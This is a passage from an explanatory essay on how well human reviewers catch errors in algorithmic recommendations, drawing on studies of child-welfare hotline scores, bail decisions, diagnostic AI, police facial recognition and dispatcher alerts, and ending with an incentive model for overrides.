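Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and two reviewers each override 5 percent of all recommendations. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of seeded errors must be wrongly overriding about 2.2 percent of correct recommendations, while one who catches 5 percent of seeded errors must be wrongly overriding 5 percent of correct ones. The seeded test can therefore distinguish the two reviewers even though they override equally often.

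The planted errors have to resemble the ones the software makes. Nearly any nurse would catch a score of 5, "can wait", on an unconscious patient, and a test full of such cases would overstate how well overrides catch errors. Past incident reports are a good source of realistic errors. The errors should also be rare, because a nurse who meets one every hour will start looking for them more than on an ordinary shift.

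In live work, a seeded error that a nurse misses must never reach the patient. For example, the software could restore the correct score as soon as the nurse confirms the false one. If the hospital cannot guarantee this, it should use simulated cases instead, although nurses who know they are being watched will probably do better than usual.

A test with few planted errors can mislead. Suppose a hospital plants 60 errors and the nurses catch none. If they caught 5 percent of errors on average, the chance of missing all 60 would be about 4.6 percent (0.95 to the 60th power), so their true catch rate is probably below about 5 percent. When reviewers catch nothing, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of planted errors. With only ten planted errors, the hospital could conclude much less, because nurses who catch one error in four would still miss all ten about 6 percent of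 the time.

A middling result is also imprecise. If the nurses catch 18 of the 60 errors, the best estimate is 30 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 43 percent. If the hospital spreads the 60 errors over 30 nurses, it learns about the group but almost nothing about any one nurse. A department that produces 10,000 scores a year and plants one error per 100 cases would need about seven months to plant 60.

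It is also hard to say when a risk score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle know the truth at the time, from prognostic tasks, where some uncertainty always remains. A scan, for example, either shows a bleed or doesn't, but a woman whom VioGén rates at low risk may be attacked even if the rating was the best anyone could have given. Even in prognosis, though, a score is clearly wrong if the software calculated it from false information. Testers can create such scores deliberately, and a county in Pennsylvania created some by accident.

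### The hotline that displayed wrong scores

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. Since August 2016, software has also used public records to give workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child in the report will be reported again or removed from home. If the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

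The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real values, so workers had seen some scores that were too low and others that were too high, usually by a small margin. The researchers could calculate the correct scores and see how workers had responded to the wrong ones. Introducing such errors deliberately in real children's cases would have been unethical.

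De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports. Among those with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of the reports whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. If they had gone by the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been about the same. Investigations also tended to support the workers' decisions. More than half of the screened-in reports whose displayed scores were too low led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other screened-in reports in that range.

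The results for wrong "mandatory" labels were weaker. Workers overrode the label, by screening out the report, in 43 percent of the cases where it was wrong and 34 percent of all cases where it appeared. That corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.2. The comparison is a little unfair to the workers, who may have had good reasons to screen out some correctly labelled reports, since they are supposed to consider more than the score.

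In a second paper on the hotline, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analyzed 23,626 reports from before and after the software arrived. Their regression accounted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds that workers screened in a report were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right.

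That is odd, because a falsely low score should not make workers more worried. The most likely explanation is that the glitch more often affected families who were at greater risk in ways that even the correct score missed. The outcomes fit this explanation, since these reports more often led to services or a reopened case once workers had screened them in. So the workers were not following the displayed score blindly, but the study cannot show how much of the difference came from their noticing that a score was wrong.

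The second paper also qualifies the first on the mandatory labels. Only 41 reports in the newer dataset carried the label by mistake. Workers seem to have screened in more of these than of similar unlabeled reports, and investigators seem to have found less reason to act on them. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but the results suggest that some workers went along with a wrong label, perhaps because screening out meant going to a supervisor. This is compatible with the first paper's finding, because workers may have resisted wrong labels more often than right ones while still accepting too many of them.

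The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the call, they could look up the correct records in the county's system, and many had screened reports before the software existed. A triage nurse who sees only a "4" on a screen would probably not do as well.

The study provides little evidence about mistakes the software makes when it is working properly, because "wrong" here means different from what the software should have displayed. When workers screened out a report, no social worker visited, so no investigation could show whether screening it out was right.

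### Second reviews, first impressions and time records

Operators can learn about decisions that left no such evidence by having someone else make them again. They give a sample of finished cases to an experienced reviewer who sees neither the software's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel arrangement from a sequential one, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. A sequential check is useful for correcting decisions, but it is a poor way to measure errors because the second person may defer to the first.

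The sample has to include cases where the reviewer accepted the recommendation. Reviewer A made 50 overrides and accepted 950 recommendations, of which 70 were wrong. A second reviewer who checks all 50 overrides and a random fifth of the acceptances (190 cases) should find about 30 corrective overrides and about 14 missed errors. Multiplying the 14 by five gives 70 missed errors, so A caught 30 of 100 errors. The same check on Reviewer B should find about 5 corrective overrides and 19 missed errors.

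Chance could easily explain the difference between 14 and 19 missed errors, but not the difference between 30 good overrides out of 50 and 5 out of 50. An operator with little money should therefore check the overrides first, which will quickly identify a reviewer like B. The operator must also check for missed errors, because a reviewer who makes two excellent overrides a year and misses every other error would pass the first check.

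Second reviewers make mistakes too. Two doctors who read the same incomplete record may both miss what it leaves out, and their agreement will look like accuracy. When they disagree, the operator needs a third opinion or later evidence, such as a scan.

The EDPS also points out that sampling does nothing for people whose cases nobody picks. It recommends samples that cover different groups of people, with closer scrutiny of cases where the risk is high or the software is unsure. (An operator that samples some groups more heavily has to correct for this when it calculates overall rates.)

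Results for separate groups can show effects that don't appear in an overall rate. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the Allegheny software, deciding alone and screening in as many reports as the workers did, would have screened in 66 percent of reports involving Black children and 51 percent of the rest. The workers, with the software's help, screened in 62 and 53 percent. Their overrides narrowed the gap from 15 points to 9, but these figures don't measure whether the overrides made the decisions more accurate.

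Measuring whether overrides catch errors requires records. The ICO expects operators to log what reviewers considered and what they did to challenge or override a decision, and to be able to re-examine decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

For work that isn't urgent, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the software's. This makes it possible to count how often reviewers switch from a correct decision to a wrong recommendation, which would appear as agreement in an ordinary log. Another approach is to compare cases with and without a recommendation, as Albright does in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* for bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, so the recommendations themselves caused some of the agreement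 between judges and software.

Time records are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the most limited. If a file takes three minutes to read and a reviewer closes it within seconds, as doctors at one American insurer reportedly did with claims, the reviewer has not read it. But a file that stays open for ten minutes may not have been read either, since the reviewer may have been on the telephone. The operator can use time records to identify reviews that were too short to be real, but it needs one of the other methods to find out whether the remaining reviews did any good.

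### When the decision hides the outcome

It is hard to judge a decision by what happens afterward, because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the defendant cannot skip the court date or commit a crime in the community, so nobody learns whether the defendant would have done either if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

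When a judge releases someone the software would have detained, the result becomes visible within months, but when a judge detains someone the software would have released, a mistake leaves no trace in the court's records. Suppose a judge detains 100 such defendants, 85 of whom would have behaved perfectly well if released. The judge has made 85 harmful overrides that the records do not show.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to deal with the missing outcomes in bail decisions. In a 2022 draft, they had noted that earlier studies, including the first study of the Allegheny hotline, could not quantify how much human discretion changes accuracy. Their data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. Software there adds up points for factors such as age and criminal record,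 and recommends releasing about 84 percent of defendants and detaining the rest. The law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release, or 18 percent of all recommendations. Because the software recommended release far more often, roughly half of the overrides were detentions, and nobody could observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers tested two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well and that every one would have misbehaved. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

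Their solution has three steps. First, they compare each judge with the software at the same release rate. For example, they compare a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants with a hypothetical court that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the software does but releases more of them will get the same result as the software.

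The second step estimates the missing outcomes. The court assigns cases to whichever judge is on shift, which is effectively random, and the judges therefore see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show how almost all of their low-score defendants behave. The researchers compare misconduct rates across stricter and more lenient judges, and extend that pattern to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everyone in the group.

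Finally, they compare each judge's misconduct rate with the software's and correct for the fact that some judges handled few cases.

They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the software when they used their discretion, while the other 10 percent did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15 percent) higher than if the software had chosen the same number of people to release. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random.

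The better and worse judges overrode the software at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on the information it used. As with Reviewer A and Reviewer B, their override rates would not have shown which judges were better.

The better and worse judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the software ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

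This finding may not apply to hospitals. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video, generally lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question from the judge. A nurse at the bedside has much more opportunity to notice something that is not in the software's data. The study also counts defendants who could not pay bail as detained, so some of the overrides may reflect the defendant's lack of money more than the judge's view of the risk. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that judges generally set high bail to keep someone in jail. However, Angelova and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern among doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification, and many doctors did no better than chance.

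The study also shows how hard it is to judge individuals by outcomes. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, yet the researchers considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify the best 10 percent. Comparisons would also be difficult in most hospitals and police forces because they do not assign cases even roughly at random. A senior nurse may get the sickest patients, and a comparison of outcomes would then make that nurse look worse than a beginner. An operator that hopes to learn from outcomes should assign cases at random wherever it safely can, and should start before it needs the results.

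## Why reviewers follow wrong recommendations

A hospital that deliberately inserts errors into its triage scores may find that its nurses catch only one in three. To improve that rate, it needs to know why they miss the others. Psychologists identified most of the likely reasons decades before hospitals used AI, by studying pilots and industrial plant operators.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a task partly because they think people are unreliable at it, yet leave a person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. That person has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which people do badly. When the machine fails, the person has to handle an unusually difficult situation with little recent practice.

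Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They attributed both automation bias and complacency (monitoring a machine too little) to how people divide their attention. People doing several things at once shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Both experts and beginners did this, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented it. Hospitals that respond to missed errors by retraining nurses are therefore unlikely to see much improvement.

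### Starting from the recommendation

A nurse who sees a "4" on the screen before meeting the patient already has an answer in mind. People who start from a given value tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The nurse may then pay most attention to whatever fits a 4, such as the patient's relaxed conversation, and attribute a fast pulse to nerves.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) measured how much wrong AI advice affects doctors trained to evaluate it critically. The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into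 the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

The doctors offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those offered flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group did so. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was therefore probably even larger.

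Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. A doctor would presumably also do worse after a respected colleague suggested the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't rule out this explanation, because all the advice came from ChatGPT and only its correctness varied.

A trial could answer this by keeping the wrong advice the same and varying its apparent source. One group would read the advice under ChatGPT's name, another would read it under a senior colleague's name, and a third would get no advice. If the ChatGPT group did worse than the colleague group, doctors would be giving extra weight to advice from the machine. If both did equally badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. The third group would show whether doctors do worse with wrong advice than with none, which the original trial could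 not establish either.

There is a further difficulty with the label "automation bias", because an automated output usually deserves some weight. A doctor who has found ChatGPT right nine times out of ten has good reason to listen to it, and will sometimes be misled without being biased at all. (The same team's follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, raised scores by 7.6 points with cues about accuracy, but those cues also helped doctors identify the wrong advice, so the result doesn't settle the argument.)

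The dispute affects which remedy a hospital should choose more than how large the risk is, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. If any plausible wrong advice does as much damage as wrong advice from AI, teaching doctors about AI's particular failings will achieve little, and the hospital would do better to reduce the number of errors that reach them.

### Doctors who judged first

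If anchoring were the main problem, reviewers should do better when they decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with recorded heart sounds. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors.

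Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96 percent accurate in earlier testing, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the second ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

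Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers also used these first answers to measure how well people did without help.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten recordings to 58 percent in the last ten. At the start, participants did worse than the AI, which was right 90 percent of the time. Later they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it. In the last ten recordings, every recommendation was wrong, so every correct answer was a corrective override. Participants who saw the AI's answer first got 65 percent right, while those who made their own judgment first got 52 percent right, about the same as chance.

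Chance could explain the gap between 65 and 52 percent in a single block, because each group had only 24 members and individual results varied a great deal. But the researchers' test across all four blocks did find that the two groups developed differently. Judging first did not help here, though it is too early to say that it does harm.

Anchoring therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because people who formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's still gave up many correct answers when it disagreed. As the AI got worse, they became less confident in their first answers, although those answers did not become measurably less accurate. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants took the disagreements as a reason to doubt themselves.

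Following the AI would have been sensible if it had still been right 96 percent of the time. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 3.2 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.04), while the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 19.2 percent (0.20 × 0.96). The AI is therefore right in about six out of seven disagreements, and the doctor should defer to it. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50 percent, the doctor is right in four out of five disagreements. The participants' mistake was not noticing the decline. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and only 18 did so when asked directly.

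A laboratory exaggerates some difficulties and removes others. In practice, systems seldom collapse within 40 cases, and a doctor can examine the patient. Because the recordings always came in the same order of reliability, fatigue may also have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures may have confused participants. However, the initial answers of those who judged first did not get worse, even though they had the same recordings and mismatched pictures. More experienced participants did no better.

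### Checks that find nothing

The participants in the heart sound study had no other tasks, but on a busy ward, a reviewer who checks one recommendation properly has less time for the next patient.

Suppose a nurse needs three minutes to check a triage score properly, and one score in 100 is wrong. Even if the checks never miss an error, the nurse spends an average of five hours checking for each one found. If one score in ten is wrong, the average is half an hour. Each error therefore takes longer to find as the software improves, and patients wait while the nurse checks, so a nurse who starts to check less is not necessarily lazy.

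Experience also discourages checking. When the nurse checks a score and finds it correct, the check seems like wasted effort. Skipping a check usually does no harm, and when it does, the nurse may not see it because the patient deteriorates on another ward. After a few months and hundreds of cases, the nurse has learned that checking is unnecessary. That lesson remains accurate until the designer changes the software or the hospital starts to see a different kind of patient.

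Even a nurse who keeps checking the recommendations will find errors harder to spot when they are rare. People who almost never see an error come to demand stronger evidence before they believe they have found one. Airport screeners have the same problem with weapons in luggage. Reliable software therefore gives reviewers little practice at catching errors.

### Facial recognition in London

Police in London have used both an unreliable facial recognition system and a much better one. Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When a passer-by looked similar enough to someone on the list, the software alerted officers in a control room. If they judged the match credible, colleagues in the street tried to stop the person and check their identity.

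Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, 14 of whom were the wrong person.

Officers caught at most just over half of the software's wrong matches, leaving aside the four people lost in the crowd. If all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, the software made 30 wrong matches, and the officers caught 16 of them. The exact share is unknown because nobody checked the identity of the people whose matches the officers rejected, apart from some whom colleagues stopped anyway.

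In the facial recognition trials that Fussey and Murray observed, officers accepted the first seven alerts they were able to act on, and six of those were wrong. Nobody rejected a match until midway through the third trial. The officers had no long record of success with the system to make them complacent, so briefings are a likely source of their trust. One officer told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", although the same briefings also stressed the importance of human judgement. Officers rejected 16 of the 35 later alerts, or 46 percent. By then they had seen several identity checks come back negative, though other things, such as the size of the watchlists, had also changed.

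Time pressure also contributed. A wanted person who walks past the camera may be gone in a minute, so control room officers sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was right. Each time, the street officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room later rejected the match. At one trial, the control room adopted a rule that officers should intervene if opinion was divided.

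In the last trial, officers in the street had handheld devices that showed them the matches directly. The police intended this partly as a second check. Street officers often overruled the control room's decisions against a stop, but never its decisions in favour of one. An arrangement like this catches fewer errors than a single reviewer. If two officers would each accept half of all wrong matches, and either can decide to make a stop, together they will act on up to three quarters of them.

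Automation bias explains only some of these decisions. An officer may knowingly accept doubtful matches because he thinks it worse to let a wanted man escape than to delay an innocent one for a few minutes. Fussey and Murray call the result a "presumption to intervene". Officers seem to have accepted the first seven alerts more out of misplaced trust in the software. In the later trials, much of their behavior looks more like a low threshold for acting.

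The software's rate of false alerts has since fallen from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, according to deployment records cited by South West Londoner. In the year to September 2025, the police arrested 962 people after deployments, and the system falsely flagged ten people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight of the ten were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, and arrested none of them.

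Officers now wrongly stop far fewer people, which matters more than how well they spot the software's errors. But with ten false alerts a year across a large police force, most officers will never see one, and they may handle it badly if they do. The software wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, who has brought a legal challenge. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprints and threatened arrest, although Thompson had shown them several identity documents, which were better evidence than the software's match.

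Officers who misunderstand what a system's output means can make similar mistakes even without time pressure. In retrospective facial recognition, investigators search stored photographs for a suspect after a crime, and they have hours or days to check a match. Yet the police inspectorate for England and Wales found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead to follow up. In a small number of cases, officers had "relied too heavily" on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police in Florida who treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

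### Doctors whose own results contradicted the system

The London officers learned to reject matches after identity checks repeatedly showed that earlier ones were wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors received feedback on every case, but it corrected them much less than the identity checks had corrected the officers.

Two online experiments included 105 doctors in the first and 118 in the second. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

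In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20 percent if they didn't. The doctors treated 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the less sensitive ones. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 (70 minus 20). On average, they rated it 51 for the less sensitive group but overestimated it at 70 for the highly sensitive group, which they had treated more often.

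The doctors' decisions made the error harder to notice. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. The classification therefore appeared to predict recovery, but only because the doctors had given the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients. To notice the error, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

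The drug in the second experiment had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. A typical doctor treated 23 or 24 "highly sensitive" patients and watched about 16 of them recover, which must have looked encouraging. The evidence that the drug didn't work came from the six or seven patients the doctor left untreated, who recovered just as often.

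These results help explain why the police officers learned faster. An officer who checks someone's identity can learn within minutes that a match was wrong. A patient's recovery doesn't show whether the classification was right, since some patients recover anyway and others never do. Doctors have to compare rates across many patients, and they cannot do this well if they have rarely departed from the system's recommendations. Feedback on most risk scores in medicine and policing is similarly indirect, when there is any. If police protect a woman because of a high VioGén rating and nobody attacks her, the officer cannot tell whether the rating was wrong or the protection worked.

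It is less clear that attributing the classification to an AI had much effect. In an earlier study by the same team, ordinary internet users made the same mistakes with a classification that the researchers did not explicitly attribute to an AI. In the first experiment with doctors, those who liked AI more, or who considered this system more reliable, did not follow the classification detectably more than the rest. Both findings fit the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong information misleads people wherever it comes from. Vinas and colleagues could not test this directly because they had no group that saw the same patients without classifications or with classifications from a human expert.

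The task was also artificial. The doctors knew only each patient's label, and nobody told them whether the classification had been validated. Doctors usually work with validated classifications, which they have good reason not to abandon after a few dozen patients. They might have relied on the label less if they had also had a medical history and an examination.

### Skills that fade

A reviewer who hands a task over to a machine gets less practice at it. Bainbridge saw this as one of the main ironies of automation, because the operator needs the skill most when the machine fails.

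The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths that could turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious spots on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at several centres before and after those centres introduced it. Doctors working without AI found such growths in a smaller share of patients after the introduction.

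This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the workload. It also does not show that patients as a whole did worse, since AI may have helped doctors find more growths in the examinations where they used it. But the finding matters for overrides because, to catch an error of omission, a doctor has to see a growth that the AI has not highlighted, which takes the same kind of searching that doctors do without AI.

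If doctors detect fewer growths after working with AI, the cause could be a loss of skill or a change of habit. A doctor used to waiting for a highlighted spot may search the rest of the image less actively, and might search properly again after a few days without the AI. A doctor who has become worse at recognising growths would need longer to recover. An operator could tell which had happened by withdrawing the AI for a few weeks and tracking how quickly detection improves.

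Most nurses who now review triage scores learned to judge urgency without them. New nurses may learn the job with a score already on the screen, and would then have no earlier skill to fall back on. Schlicker and colleagues note that asking people to judge a case before seeing the recommendation may preserve skills, even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

### When staff ignore good advice

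All these mechanisms lead reviewers to accept too many recommendations, but reviewers also reject correct ones. In Copenhagen, software analysed emergency calls and estimated second by second whether the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions immediately, so the dispatcher has to recognise the arrest quickly and tell the caller what to do.

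Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019. When machine-learning software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it alerted the dispatcher in a random half of the calls and hid the alert in the rest. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software was correct. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of the arrests with the alert and 90.5 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

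The alert also did not make dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests faster. Those who saw it recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see it. In 22 calls, the dispatcher never recognised the arrest, even though the alert was on the screen.

Those 22 decisions were harmful overrides, but the dispatchers had some excuse. Of the 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown to them, 2,122 (82 percent) were false, and people who find alerts wrong four times out of five will start to discount them. Yet following every alert might still have been the better policy. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had seen and obeyed every alert in both halves of the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses. That is about 28 extra responses for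 each additional arrest recognised, and a 2.7 percent increase in ambulances sent with lights and sirens. A service might well think this worthwhile, though recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee that the patient survives. Individual dispatchers are badly placed to judge this because they mainly experience the false alarms.

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the general tendency to reject good automated advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who introduced the term in 2015, found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had made fewer than a human. According to an essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found such aversion, most strongly among highly trained experts.

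In some medical trials, doctors who had software to help them did worse than the software alone, which aversion to algorithms could explain. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases, compared with 74 percent for doctors with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In *CheXaid*, an older study of tuberculosis, doctors with an algorithm's help were right on 65 percent of chest X-rays, while the algorithm alone was right on 79 percent of the same X-rays. We can't be sure that doctors distrusted the software in either study. They may have asked the language model poor questions, or been unable to tell which of its answers to believe.

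The JAMA essay concludes from such evidence that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor to correct its mistakes will probably make care worse. Two of its four authors have business interests in medical AI, and much of the evidence on diagnosis comes from simulated cases. But the essay also relies on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the people. This is also to be expected when the AI makes few errors, because a reviewer then has many more chances to override a correct recommendation than to fix a wrong one.

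Such averages can hide how much the effect of human review depends on whether the system is working, as the heart sound study suggests. Participants lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the system was working well and raised it by 58 points when it had failed completely. If those were the only two conditions, and all errors were equally bad, reviewers would improve overall accuracy only if the system failed in more than about 13 percent of cases. Few hospitals would keep a system that failed that often in use for long. But a reviewer may also be the first person to notice that the system has failed, which would benefit every later patient.

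### What pushes reliance up or down

No single experiment has varied all the conditions that might matter, so any account of them must rely on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways. London and Copenhagen still make a useful comparison. The first seven alerts that London officers acted on were about as unreliable as the Copenhagen alerts, yet the officers accepted all seven, while the Copenhagen dispatchers behaved as if they had received none.

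One difference between the dispatchers and the officers was the information they could compare with the alert. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics who could hear the caller and ask questions, while the officers had two photographs, one of them often taken in a moving crowd. Reviewers who have their own source of information seem more willing to disagree with software, as the call workers in Allegheny County did when a glitch gave them wrong scores. Their disagreement does harm, however, when the software is right.

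Reviewers are probably also more likely to follow wrong recommendations when a system's mistakes are hard to see. A false alarm annoys the person who receives it and is usually obvious within a minute or two, but a wrong low score attracts no attention. Alarm systems therefore tend to lose their users' trust, sometimes more than they deserve, while systems that sort people into categories without raising alarms can keep it for years. Staff can also trust the same software both too little and too much if they are tired of its warnings but assume there is no danger when it doesn't give one.

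Claims about accuracy can raise trust before anyone has used the system. The London briefings and the 96 percent figure in the heart sound study both encouraged reviewers to expect more than they got. A heavy workload can make reviewers more or less likely to follow a recommendation, since a busy reviewer takes whichever option needs less effort.

Expertise does not reliably predict whether a reviewer will follow a wrong recommendation. The JAMA essay says that experts are the most averse to algorithms, but experience made no difference in the heart sound study, and the doctors in the drug experiments made the same mistakes as the public. How reviewers rate their own ability against the software's may matter more than their qualifications. The participants who judged heart sounds first had become less sure of themselves, though no less skilled.

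The same reviewer can rely on software too much in some cases and too little in others. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors tend to reject correct recommendations that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it. A hospital that warns these doctors about AI errors, or praises the AI to them, will probably change how readily they override recommendations without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

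## Designing an override that people will use

When a nurse suspects that a triage score is wrong, the decision whether to change it depends partly on what will happen to the nurse afterwards. A hospital should therefore look at how it treats staff who override scores before it redesigns the screen.

### What an override costs the reviewer

Suppose that the nurse gets 10 units of blame if harm follows an override, because everybody will ask why the nurse went against the software. If harm follows from accepting the software's recommendation, the nurse gets only 2, because most colleagues would have done the same. Filling in the override form adds a burden of 0.5 units in time and annoyance. For simplicity, assume that a wrong decision always leads to harm and a right one never does.

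Let p be the nurse's estimate of the probability that the software is wrong. Following the score costs the nurse 2p on average, and overriding it costs 10(1 − p) + 0.5. Overriding pays only when

2p > 10(1 − p) + 0.5

which means when p is above 87.5 percent. A nurse who is 80 percent sure that the score is wrong is personally better off leaving it alone. If both mistakes brought equal blame and both choices took equal paperwork, the threshold would be 50 percent.

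Abolishing the form would lower the threshold only to 83.3 percent. Keeping the form but cutting the blame after an override from 10 to 2 would lower it to 62.5 percent. Forms are easier to change than blame, so a hospital may be tempted to shorten the form and leave the blame unchanged.

The effect on patients can be large. Reviewer A, from the earlier example, had a sensitivity of about 1.5 and worked with software that was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If such a reviewer estimates probabilities accurately, signal detection theory predicts these results at different thresholds:

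| How sure the reviewer must be before overriding | Errors caught, out of 100 | Right recommendations spoiled, out of 900 | Units of harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 2 | 0 | 294 |
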